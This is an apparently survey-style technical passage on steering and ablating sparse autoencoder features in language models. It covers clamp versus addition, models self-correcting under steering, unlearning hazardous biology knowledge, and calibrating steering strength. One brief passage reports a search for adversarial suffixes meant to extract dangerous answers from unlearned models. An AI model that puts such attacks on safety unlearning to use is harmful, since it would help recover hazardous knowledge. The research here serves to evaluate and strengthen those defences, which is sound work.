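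A paired experiment could test whether clamping works better than adding. If a researcher runs both with the same strength and the same random choices, on a prompt that doesn't activate the feature, the two answers should be identical up to the first token where the feature activates. Any benefit from clamping must appear after that token. A third version could add 8.5 only on tokens where the feature is inactive. If clamping helps because it pushes less on active tokens, this version should also beat ordinary addition.

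### Does clamping overcome resistance?

The other proposal is that later parts of the model activate "suppressor" features that counteract the steering, and that clamping overcomes them by holding the steered feature at a fixed level.

This is hard to reconcile with the way an SAE clamp works. Suppressors in later layers act after the edit, so a clamp at layer 15 can't respond to them. The layers before the edit aren't steered, so they can react only to the text the steered model has already written. Even if that text reduced the feature's natural activation, clamping would only bring it back up to 8.5, while addition would leave it at 8.5 or higher, so at equal strength an SAE clamp never pushes forward harder than addition does.

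A clamp that sets the whole component of h along d could push harder than adding does. On a token that starts at −1 along d, setting the component to 5 takes a push of 6, while adding 5 or clamping an inactive SAE feature at 5 pushes by only 5. This kind of clamp compensates for anything that pushes h backwards along d before the edit. The code example published with the Eiffel Tower experiment covers only addition, so it is unclear which clamp the experiment used. If it set the whole component, clamping may have worked better partly because it pushed harder.

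However, models sometimes resist steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a steered model can go off topic, write that it has made a mistake and return to the question while the steering continues. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while adding a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability, but included an irrelevant reference to a law of optics.

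The team asked five models to explain 38 everyday and academic topics while steering them with unrelated features. They set the strength for each feature so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. A judge model counted only explicit restarts. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models successfully corrected themselves in less than 1% of theirs. Without steering, none of the 7,892 responses contained a restart.

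Restarts were most common at strengths just below the calibrated value. With weaker steering the model had little to correct, and with stronger steering it repeated itself. Self-correction doesn't depend on SAE features, since the model also corrected itself successfully in 3.6% of responses when steered with directions derived from Wikipedia articles.

One of the smaller models was Llama 3.1 8B, which was used in the Eiffel Tower experiment. Its rate of successful restarts was below 1%, so explicit self-correction is probably too rare to explain why clamping did better in that experiment. The model might still counteract the intervention without writing a correction, which the judge would not count.

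McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether a model needs to detect the steering to restart its answer. They gave the unsteered 70B model the beginning of an off-topic answer, presented as the model's own, and let the model continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same prompts. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes correction harder.

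For 447 self-corrections, McKenzie and colleagues scored how relevant the text was under continued steering. It scored 8.7 with no help, 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage from the unsteered model, and 54.5 when it followed the model's own correction. They conclude that on-topic context explains only about half of the recovery, so something else may also help the model stay on topic. But they counted only corrections that improved the answer, which could raise the last score even if the model has no special internal resistance to steering.

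Removing features gives more direct evidence. The team found 26 features whose activity differed between responses that matched their prompts and responses paired with the wrong prompts. Setting all 26 to zero during steering cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce successful corrections. Most restarts still occurred without the 26 features. About half of the 26 were more active on matching text, so the group doesn't just detect off-topic writing.

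All the steering in this study was additive. To test the suppression hypothesis, a researcher could repeat the study with both kinds of clamp, giving each mode its own best strength, and measure how much of the steered direction remains at later layers. If clamping works by overcoming suppression, more of the direction should remain than with addition, and clamping's advantage should shrink when the 26 features are set to zero.

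## When does removing a feature change behaviour, and when does it fail?

Zero ablation changes only the tokens on which a feature fires, so its side effects are small. It works well if the feature carries most of the information the model uses. In the best-known attempt to remove a body of knowledge, however, zeroing a relevant feature made no noticeable difference, presumably because the information reached later layers in other ways. To remove knowledge, researchers have mostly turned to negative clamping, which is more forceful but isn't really removal.

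### Acting only where the feature fires

If a feature fires on one token in a thousand, zeroing it affects the other 999 only through their attention to the altered token. The refusal clamp that O'Brien and colleagues tested was not limited in this way, which may be one reason it made the model worse at maths.

In *Sieve*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) used a conditional edit on a practical problem. Benchify, a company that generates software tests with language models, wanted fuzz tests, which run a program on many varied inputs to find bugs. The tests raised fewer false alarms when they used ordinary string functions instead of regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. But the model kept writing regular expressions, and stronger wording in its long system prompt made it break other instructions.

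The team trained SAEs on a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions, at layers 8, 10 and 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. During generation, their code shifts h along the decoder directions of the chosen features only when those features fire. They report that this beat the baselines they tried, including prompting.

In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, a thread on the AI Alignment Forum, Marks called this the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice, if the result holds up. He was surprised that steering had fewer side effects than a better prompt. A reply said this was because the edit does nothing unless the feature fires, whereas a prompt is present on every input. If so, the advantage depends on how well the encoder detects regular expressions. Zeroing a feature is always conditional in this way, as another commenter's question implied.

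Acting conditionally can explain why the SAE features beat prompting, but probably not the whole result. According to Marks, the team also tried detecting and steering with directions from supervised probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations. This method could act conditionally too, so the SAE features must have beaten it for another reason. The SAE features may have been better detectors, or the labelled data may have been poor. Marks put the chance that the team got unlucky with the data at about 30%.

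A conditional method could work without changing the model's activations: a program could use regular expressions to find broken rules in the output and make the model try again. One commenter calculated that if a model breaks a rule 10% of the time, this takes 1.11 attempts on average, but with twenty such rules it takes 8.2. Reducing each rule's failure rate to 1% would lower the average for twenty rules to 1.2. The Sieve team replied that they hadn't considered this baseline and that it was worth trying. At the time of the discussion, Benchify had not put the steering into production.

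### Biology knowledge that survived zeroing

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Google models, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 2 2B. They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 for Gemma 2B.

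One feature, at layer 9 of 18 in that model, fires on text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. Its maximum activation on WMDP-Bio is 10.88. On a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats, it fired mainly on option A, the correct answer. The team clamped it at different values wherever it fired:

| Clamped at | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, with a probability above 99%, as without the edit |
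| −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | Probability begins to move from A to C |
| −18 to −20 | C, with a probability above 99% |

Accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions did not fall at clamp values down to −30. Clamping randomly chosen features that fired on the same prompt either left the knowledge in place or caused large side effects.

On a token where the biology feature is at its maximum, zeroing it moves h by 10.88, while clamping it at −20 moves h by 30.88. The clamp, which changed the answer, therefore moved h nearly three times as far as the feature's largest contribution.

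It is also unclear whether the knowledge was gone. The model now got five of the 24 orderings right, about as many as guessing would. But in the ordering above, it gave almost all its probability to a wrong answer, whereas a model without the knowledge should spread its probability across the options. Farrell and colleagues distinguish between destroying knowledge and replacing it with something false, and leave open which is easier or more desirable.

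A model can do fairly well on WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology. Even when the team left out the question text, the older Gemma chose the right answer in every ordering of the options for 39 of the 172 questions. Across the benchmark, the longest option is correct 42% of the time. Removing a model's biology knowledge wouldn't necessarily change the answers it can get right without that knowledge.

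In Gemma 2 2B, the team clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at layer 3 to negative values. They chose features that fired often on text about bioweapons but on fewer than about 1% of tokens in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their baseline was RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on dangerous text while preserving them on ordinary text.

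Clamping SAE features and RMU could both bring WMDP-Bio accuracy down to similar levels. Clamping did more damage to unrelated MMLU answers than RMU did, but it increased the model's loss on web text less. Using 10 features raised that loss less than using 20 or 50. Clamping more features can cover more of the subject, but each one is another source of side effects.

### Other places the concept can be

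An SAE may divide a concept among several features, as the largest Sonnet dictionary did with San Francisco. Suppose features A, B and C each represent part of one concept, with activations of 4, 3 and 3, and the later layers respond to the total. The model answers correctly if the total is above 2. The last column adds 3 units of the concept that the SAE failed to capture and left in the reconstruction error.

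| Intervention | Total from the features | Total including the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, correct | 13, correct |
| Zero A | 6, correct | 9, correct |
| Zero A and B | 3, correct | 6, correct |
| Zero A, B and C | 0, wrong | 3, correct |
| Clamp A at −5 | 1, wrong | 4, correct |
| Clamp A at −8 | −2, wrong | 1, wrong |

Zeroing the features one at a time would not change the answer, even in the middle column, where together they carry all the information. Clamping A at −5 does change the answer there because it cancels most of what B and C contribute. The bat question shows the same pattern. Its answer stays the same at zero and switches at a negative value, but Farrell and colleagues didn't test whether other features were carrying the answer.

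Removing a concept may require finding every feature that represents it, but one good feature may be enough to add it. Louapre found that steering several Eiffel Tower features at once was only marginally better than steering one. A feature that steers well can therefore be a poor choice for removal.

Zeroing every relevant feature would still leave the concept in the reconstruction error, which most interventions keep. When Farrell and colleagues removed this error by replacing Gemma 2 2B's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the loss on web text rose by 0.89, which makes the actual next token about 2.4 times less likely on average. It is unknown how much of the information lost with the error is about biology.

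There may be no definitive list of features to delete. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that an SAE's features aren't uniquely determined, even with perfect reconstruction and a fixed level of sparsity, so another equally good SAE could divide biology into different features.

*Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) tries to make features easier to remove by changing how the SAE learns them. It adds a contrastive loss to the usual training objective to favour features that respond selectively to the target knowledge. Its mathematical analysis shows that such features score better on the combined objective when they are compatible with good reconstruction, but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

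### Do later layers repair the loss?

Removing part of a model can also have less effect than expected because later parts partly compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely next token, also helped offset the change. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might make it robust to losing them.

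*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models also compensate when a single attention head is removed, including on ordinary training text. The compensation was imperfect and noisy. Part of it came from a small number of "erasure" neurons, which normally cancel some of what earlier components write.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation after a component is removed is explained more simply by later neurons following the same rule as before than by a backup switching on. Suppose a component adds 10 units in favour of an answer, and a later neuron always responds by subtracting 4, for a net effect of 6. Once the component is removed, the neuron has nothing to oppose, so the answer loses 6 units instead of 10. The 4-unit difference looks like repair, but it arises because the neuron no longer subtracts anything.

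They tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved those neurons in steps from their normal values to their values on the opposite statement, and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

Of 81 components that these neurons could influence, 68 had contributions that varied roughly linearly with the neurons' signal. 52 of them supported the verdict more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the results at settings in between, which is good evidence for a gradual response over that range rather than a backup that switches on at some threshold.

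The same rule would partly counteract a negative clamp. If the component in the example were clamped to −5, the opposing neuron would add 2 units, leaving −3. Ahmad and colleagues saw opposing neurons start to support the verdict once the signal had reversed far enough, although the response levelled off at strong reversals.

The study covers one task and intervenes on neurons, not SAE features. It also doesn't rule out real backups that stay inactive until something fails. Removing a feature has a smaller effect than its direct contribution suggests if another component was already counteracting it, whereas a backup could keep the concept available after the feature is gone.

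### Zero, an average or the whole direction

Ahmad and colleagues also object to treating zero as the absence of information. Suppose a neuron reads 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. Its information about truth is in the difference between those values, and the neutral setting is 5. They put any new value v on a common scale:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the two natural values, and Δ is the opposite statement's value minus the current one. A λ of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the neutral midpoint, and −1 sets it to the opposite statement's value. For a true statement in the example, m is 5 and Δ is −2. Zero ablation gives λ = −5, so it moves the neuron five times as far below the midpoint as a false statement would.

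Sparse SAE features mostly avoid this problem. If a feature has a value of 6 when its concept is present and 0 when it isn't, zeroing it corresponds to a λ of −1 and returns it to its normal value without the concept. Mean ablation is the fairer baseline for neurons and for the few features that are active most of the time, because zero is an unusual value for them.

The average is neutral only if the reference dataset is suitable. If 90% of its statements are true, the neuron's average is 5.8. Setting the neuron to that value on a true statement gives λ = 0.8, which removes very little. Even a balanced dataset gives a neutral result only on average. In experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, mean ablation reached a λ of magnitude 5.1 on pairs of statements whose natural values were close together.

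Projection ablation can succeed where zeroing misses part of the concept. If the decoder directions of B and C in the earlier example each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with A's, projecting out A's direction removes 4 + 2.4 + 2.4 = 8.8 units along it, while zeroing A removes only 4. Projection also removes any part of the reconstruction error that lies along that direction, and it works even when the encoder fails to detect the concept.

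Removing a direction also removes part of any harmless feature that overlaps with it, such as one for the immune system. Affine editing instead sets the component along that direction to its average on harmless text, so the component's value isn't unusual for such text. The overlap is still a problem, because the immune-system feature can no longer change the component.

A commenter under Marks's post expected projection to be fairly harmless unless the direction was present. This should hold if the component along the direction is close to zero on ordinary text. If it is large, projection changes every token, including those unrelated to the concept. Using the encoder to decide when to project would limit this damage but bring back the risk of missed detections.

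Farrell and colleagues used clamping and negative scaling rather than projection, so their results don't show whether removing the whole component would have changed the answer about bats.

### What a negative clamp does instead

Zeroing a feature requires no choice of strength, and it moves h by no more than the feature's own activation. With a negative clamp, the researcher chooses the strength and can make it as large as they like, so the clamp can keep subtracting the concept's direction after h no longer contains the concept. A strong negative clamp can reduce a model's accuracy either by cancelling the knowledge or by disrupting the computation.

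Farrell and colleagues tested whether the directions of the biology features mattered. They used those features' encoders to decide when to act, but applied the negative clamp to randomly chosen features. In Gemma 2 2B, this caused much less forgetting than clamping the biology features and raised the loss on web text more, so the biology directions did matter. In the older Gemma 2B, the random directions worked just as well. There, the intervention may have worked by detecting biology text and disrupting the model whenever it appeared.

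They also compared two rules for setting a feature's activation. Multiplying by −2 turns an activation of 10 into −20 and an activation of 1 into −2, whereas a fixed clamp at −20 sets both to −20. The fixed clamp caused similar forgetting with fewer side effects, especially when applied to several features. *SAeUron* (2025) instead uses a negative multiplier to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

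Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, used much stronger clamps on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. One method clamps five biology features at −300 when they exceed a small threshold. Another watches ten biology features, and when any of them exceeds the threshold, it clamps a single different feature, labelled as relating to refusal, at −500. Guessing would score 25% on both tests:

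| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Five features at −300 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| One refusal feature at −500 | 27.2% | 53.5% |

By this measure, the refusal clamp removed more hazardous knowledge than the other methods, but it also removed more general knowledge. Pushing a refusal feature backwards has no obvious connection with forgetting biology, so it seems more likely that the clamp disrupted the model more broadly. The team also searched for a suffix that would make the modified models give a dangerous answer. Both the RMU model and the one with the refusal clamp produced gibberish, which is safe, but a model that only lacked some facts wouldn't respond that way.

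### Choosing which prompts to change

Clamping features strongly does less harm if it is limited to the right prompts. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, that uses the whole prompt to decide whether to clamp. It measures the share of tokens on which any of the selected biology features fires. If that share is higher than in 95% of WikiText passages, the method clamps all the selected features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged.

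This gives up part of zeroing's restraint, since within a flagged prompt it also pushes tokens where the features are silent. In return, an isolated biology word in an otherwise harmless prompt is less likely to trigger the clamp. Muhamed and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma 2 2B, using 522 WMDP-Bio questions that the unmodified model got right in every ordering. For each method, the table gives the settings that caused the most forgetting while keeping at least 99% of the MMLU score:

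| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy | MT-Bench (general quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
| Clamping by Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 7.21 |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% | 7.78 |

The guardrails brought accuracy close to guessing with almost no loss on MMLU. Both SAE methods clamp features to negative values at layer 3, so better targeting probably accounts for much of the difference. The methods also select features differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking the whole prompt.

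The 99% requirement also affects RMU's position in the table, because RMU can remove more knowledge if the researcher accepts more side effects. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) used RMU to lower Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 55.3% to 27.8%, but its MMLU accuracy also fell, from 46.3% to 42.8%.

### Removing the feature by retraining

Clamping a feature while the model runs leaves the knowledge in the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the clamp, so this kind of unlearning suits models that users can reach only through a company's servers.

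CRISP fine-tunes the model instead. Ashuach and colleagues find features that fire more on dangerous text than on harmless text from the same field. They then train a small set of extra weights to reduce those features' activations on the dangerous text at several layers. The training also keeps h close to its original value on the harmless text.

On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 68.3% to 30.9%, compared with 34.5% for RMU. Accuracy on ordinary biology questions fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%, while RMU reduced it to 67.8%. But the fluency score for text about biology dropped from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2, which was still better than RMU's 0.56.

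CRISP's training can't push a feature's activation lower than zeroing does, because an ordinary SAE encoder has no negative outputs. CRISP may succeed where zeroing failed because it suppresses many features at several layers, which leaves the concept fewer ways to affect the output. Fine-tuning can also change parts of h that the SAE doesn't capture. Adding the suppressed features back to the fine-tuned model would help show whether their absence causes the forgetting.

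## How should the strength be set?

There is no formula for a good strength, so researchers try several and keep the best. They can't copy a number from another paper. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) starts steering Gemma 2 9B at a strength of 400, whereas the best strength for the Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B was 8.5. Much of this gap comes from the scale of the features' activations. One of the Gemma features reaches an activation of 98.9 on maths prompts, while the Eiffel Tower feature never exceeded 4.77 on its reference dataset.

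### Three units for the same push

The raw coefficient α equals the distance h moves only if the direction has length 1, and it doesn't in the main experiments by Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

The steering factor corrects for some features being naturally more active than others. But it relies on a maximum activation that varies with the reference dataset and can be set by a single unusual token. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of this by replacing the maxima listed on Neuronpedia with maxima from their own data. The average SAE score fell from 0.165 to 0.152, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They tuned the factor for each concept, so a different maximum only shifted the range of strengths they tried. If a researcher copied one fixed factor, a different maximum would change the strength they applied.

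The third unit is α as a fraction of the typical norm of h, which measures the push relative to the rest of the activation. This better reflects how the push affects later layers, because they rescale their input before processing it.

For the Eiffel Tower feature, with a maximum of 4.77 and a typical norm of about 15 at layer 15, the units convert as follows:

| α | Multiple of the maximum | Fraction of the norm | Result |
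|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.32 | Almost no change |
| 7.5 | 1.6 | 0.50 | The tower starts to appear and quality drops |
| 8.5 | 1.8 | 0.57 | Best overall score |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.3 | Almost always gibberish above this point |
| 47.7 | 10 | 3.2 | Gibberish |

Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum activation worked. The Eiffel Tower feature's maximum is about a third of its model's activation norm, but Anthropic hasn't published the equivalent ratio for Sonnet. If the bridge feature's maximum were a twentieth of Sonnet's norm, ten times that maximum would be only half the norm. It is therefore unknown whether Sonnet tolerated a much larger intervention than the Eiffel Tower feature's model or received a similar one.

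Some methods avoid the problem of scale by setting an angle. COAST, from *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), moves each activation until it has a chosen cosine similarity with the steering direction. If h starts at right angles to the Eiffel Tower direction, adding 8.5 gives a cosine of 0.49. A cosine can't exceed 1, so it is easier to compare across models, though two models could still differ in how large a rotation they tolerate.

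### Norms grow with depth

In Llama 3.1 8B, the norm of h is roughly equal to the layer number. Some growth is expected, since every layer adds to the residual stream. If each layer added a vector of the same length at right angles to the rest, the norm would grow with the square root of the number of layers. The actual growth is faster, so later layers must add longer vectors or vectors that point partly in the same direction as h.

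The same α is therefore a weaker intervention in a later layer. An α of 8.5 is nearly three times the norm at layer 3, about 77% of it at layer 11, 57% at layer 15 and 37% at layer 23. A researcher who moves an intervention to another layer should at least rescale α by the ratio of the norms before testing it. The estimate for Llama comes from the opening lines of *Moby Dick*, so it is only a rough guide to other text.

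### Sweeping a range of strengths

The standard way to choose a strength is a sweep, which means trying several and keeping the best. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 factors on five instructions and reported its score on five others. The separate test matters because the highest of 14 noisy averages is usually partly luck. Suppose all the factors were equally good, and each response had a 15% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scored 0. Every factor's true average would be 0.15, but if the results at different factors were independent, the highest of the 14 averages over five responses would typically be about 0.45. Testing on new instructions removes this bias from the reported score, but it doesn't make the choice of factor more reliable.

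Five instructions are very few for making that choice. The Eiffel Tower study tested each setting on 400 prompts, so a difference between settings had to be about 14% of the standard deviation of the individual scores to be statistically significant. The same formula gives about 39% for 50 prompts and 124% for five. Using the same prompts at every strength helps because differences in prompt difficulty then don't distort the comparison.

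The judge's scores can also be wrong. In one example printed in AxBench, ReFT-r1 steers the model towards positive sentiments at a factor of 1.2. The instruction was to explain natural selection, but the response is full of laughter, picnics and companionship and never explains it. Its scores are 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction, roughly the opposite of what it deserves. Another example in the paper has the same scores, so this could be a copying error rather than a mistake by the judge. Either way, it is worth reading some of the responses before settling on a strength.

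With 140 responses per concept and three scores for each response, a sweep of this kind takes 420 calls to the judge. If each call uses about 400 input tokens and 100 output tokens, judging costs around 5 cents per feature at the prices Wu and colleagues give for GPT-4o mini. At that rate, judging all 34 million features in the largest Sonnet dictionary would cost about $1.7 million, so a researcher who wants to test a whole dictionary needs a default strength or a cheaper measure.

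In AxBench, small clamping factors had much the same effect as large ones, raising the concept score and lowering the instruction score. Someone who tested only a few strengths to save money, and assumed that the effect rose steadily between them, would have been misled. A correct clamp at 0.4 times the maximum should be a mild intervention, so the result may be another sign that the code followed the incomplete clamping formula printed in the paper, which can move h a long way even when the factor is small.

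### Finding the limit first

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a search in two stages. It relies on their finding that the useful strengths lie below the point where a few tokens take over:

1. Raise α until the output clearly degenerates, and take the last strength before that as the upper limit. The signs are that a few tokens have almost all the probability, or that the predictions no longer depend on the prompt.
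2. Below that limit, choose the strength that gives the most of the concept within a quality budget, such as a maximum increase in cross-entropy.

A researcher could narrow the range of α before starting the compute-intensive scoring with a judge. They could keep doubling α and compare the model's next-token probabilities after a dozen unrelated prompts. Once the probabilities are nearly identical across prompts, α is too high.

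The three-word example from the simplified model shows how the second stage works. Without steering, the probability of a joyful word is 0.40. If cross-entropy may increase by at most 0.1, α can be about 0.38, which raises that probability to 0.61. Doubling the limit allows an α of about 0.54 and a probability of 0.70. In this model, the concept's probability always rises with α, so the best strength is the highest one within the limit. In a real model, the concept can fade before α reaches the limit, so the researcher still has to measure how strongly the concept appears.

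The theory doesn't specify how large the budget should be. That depends on the purpose, since a demonstration for fun can tolerate more damage than a tool people rely on. Using the harmonic mean sets the budget implicitly, because it weights the concept, relevance and fluency equally.

### Searching over several features

Sweeps become impractical when a researcher steers several features at once. Testing every combination of ten strengths for eight features would take 100 million tests. The Eiffel Tower study instead used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the score and the uncertainty at untested settings, and uses these predictions to choose the next test.

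The study identified 19 features for the Eiffel Tower across seven layers, leaving out those that seemed to represent Paris, towers in general or fragments of the word "Eiffel". It steered only the eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23, where features are more likely to represent abstract concepts. For the search, it divided each feature's strength by its layer number so that the same range suited every layer.

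Each trial used one prompt and one response. Averaging over many prompts would have made each result more precise, but most of the effort would have gone to clearly bad settings. The search retested the most promising setting every five steps to guard against lucky results.

The harmonic mean also couldn't distinguish between failed settings that scored zero, even if one was closer to working than another. For these settings, the study added a small penalty based on how repetitive the text was and how improbable it was under the unsteered model.

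The overall score barely rose. With two or eight features, fluency and instruction-following improved, but the concept score fell slightly. The features may be largely redundant, since those in layers 15 and 19 share several of their strongest examples. A push at layer 15 is also still in the residual stream at layer 19, so the second push may mostly repeat the first. Or the search may have missed the best setting because the scores were so noisy. The judge didn't always count a mention of Paris or of a large metal structure as a reference to the tower, which would have lowered the scores for subtle steering.

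### Leaving the choice to a tool

Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a tool called Auto Steer that chooses both the features and their strengths. The user types a request such as "be funny". The tool generates examples with and without that behaviour, finds the SAE features that distinguish the two sets, and optimises a value for each feature.

A small test in January 2025 compared Auto Steer with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. It used ten requests with 30 prompts each, and a judge model scored behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and changed the behaviour less than adding the request to the end of the prompt did. Combining the two changed the behaviour most but also lowered coherence.

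In one case, Auto Steer was supposed to make the model more creative, but when asked for a story about a magical forest, the model began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas". Loops like this suggest that the strength was too high for the prompt, although the test can't distinguish a bad strength from a bad choice of features. On the 70B model, Auto Steer also did worse than a method in which a language model picked three features from a list of ten and chose their strengths. The test was a week-long project with an arbitrary set of requests, and Goodfire has since updated its software, so the results may not apply to later versions.

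### Adapting the strength to the prompt

A sweep produces one strength for all prompts. Nearly all existing methods use a fixed strength, according to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026). Any fixed strength is a compromise, because a strength that works for one prompt can fail on another, as happened with the Eiffel Tower feature.

The simplified model has the same property. In the three-word example, "happy" was most likely at an α of about 0.83. If the prompt were gloomier, with unsteered probabilities of 0.01 for "ecstatic", 0.09 for "happy" and 0.90 for "tired", the peak for "happy" would move to 1.73. Taimeskhanov and colleagues take this as a reason to adapt the strength to the prompt, and point to methods proposed in 2025 by Hedström and colleagues and by Ferrando and colleagues.

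One way to adapt the strength is to measure how much difference steering would make. Dynamic Activation Composition, which *One Token Can Be Enough* includes among its adaptive rules, predicts each token twice, once without steering and once at a maximum strength. It then sets the strength for that token to the KL divergence between the two predictions, a measure of how much their probabilities differ, capped at the maximum. For example, if the aim is to make the model write in French, steering barely changes the next word once the model is in the middle of a French sentence, so the strength falls towards zero.

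This rule needs two forward passes per token, which roughly doubles the computation. It would also set a high strength for a push that turns the text into gibberish, because that changes the predictions a lot too. The maximum strength therefore still needs careful tuning.

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, set the strength according to where the activation lies relative to the model's usual activations. They report accurate control and text that stays coherent. This approach makes sense if text breaks down because steering pushes activations outside their usual range, since an activation that is already unusual has less room to move than a typical one.

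*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) sets the strength separately for each token. Its hypothesis is that activations sit in stable regions, or basins, and that steering fails when it stops short of the next basin or overshoots it. The method therefore moves each activation to the lowest point of a neighbouring basin, up to a maximum strength. If that point were at 8 along the steering direction, a token starting at 3 would need a push of 5 and one starting at −1 would need 9. A fixed strength of 7 would push the first token too far and the second not far enough.

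In the paper's tests of steering the model away from English, this approach did better than fixed strengths, including tuned ones. The advantage was larger on tokens unlike those used for tuning. The paper also calculated an upper bound by choosing the best strength separately for every test case. Even the best strength sometimes failed, because some activations never produced a non-English token at any strength. Most of these came from the middle of a word, where few continuations are plausible.

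A model can also learn the strength from examples. The method in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* keeps the steering direction fixed and trains a second vector that computes a coefficient from the context at each layer. Training needs a small set of prompts with the desired responses. Keeping the direction fixed preserves its original meaning, which training could change.

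*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) adapts the strength by multiplying selected coordinates of an activation instead of adding a constant to them, so large values change more than small ones. But a coordinate at zero stays at zero. If the same rule were applied to an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower, it could amplify a mention of the tower but couldn't introduce one into an answer about business ideas.

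### Letting the strength fade

Strong steering may help at the start of an answer and do harm later. Xie encountered this when steering the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to solve maths problems step by step. With a constant strength of 600, the 2B model wrote "Since" over and over. At 200, it kept some of its accuracy but still did poorly.

The solution was to reduce the strength with each generated token. If t is the number of tokens generated so far, the strength is

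αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

where ω and k control how quickly it fades. After each edit, the method also restores the activation's original norm. With a starting strength of 400 and ω at 0.5, the schedule is:

| Tokens generated | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 267 | 119 | 79 |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 133 | 15 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 80 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

Fast fading worked best, with k at 3 or 4. Most of the push then falls on the first few tokens, so the intervention mainly affects how the answer begins. Xie compared it with simply adding a single word to the prompt, "Since" for the smaller model and "to" for the larger one. The table shows accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K, counting an answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the output:

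| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.4% |
| One SAE feature, fading | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| One added word | 18.4% | 51.6% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 69.7% |

Steering more than doubled the accuracy of both models, but adding one word had almost the same effect. On the larger model, the two methods differed by about eight of the 1,319 test problems. Adding "First" to that model's prompt beat both, with 58.2% accuracy.

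The choice of k may also have inflated the steered results. The best scores across the values of k compared, 52.16% on GSM8K and 70.80% on another maths test, are identical to those in the main results. This suggests that the same problems were used to choose k and to measure the final accuracy, a bias that AxBench avoids by splitting its instructions.

Fading suits tasks where a good start is enough, but a constant strength makes more sense for a property that should last throughout the answer. Xie used a constant strength of 200 to make the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write in capitals. Steering with one SAE feature produced capitals in 81.6% of responses, compared with 70.1% for a direct instruction. The feature's Neuronpedia label refers to rules and conditions in user agreements, which often appear in capitals.

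*One Token Can Be Enough* uses a simpler schedule called Prefix Steering, which keeps the strength constant for the first few positions and then stops steering. At its shortest, it edits only the last token of the prompt. The paper also describes strengths that fall linearly to zero or decay exponentially. To end an intervention that sets a target, such as a clamp or a fixed cosine, the researcher has to stop applying the rule, because a target of zero would still change the activation. Clamping a feature to zero, for example, removes it.

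### Which tokens and which layers

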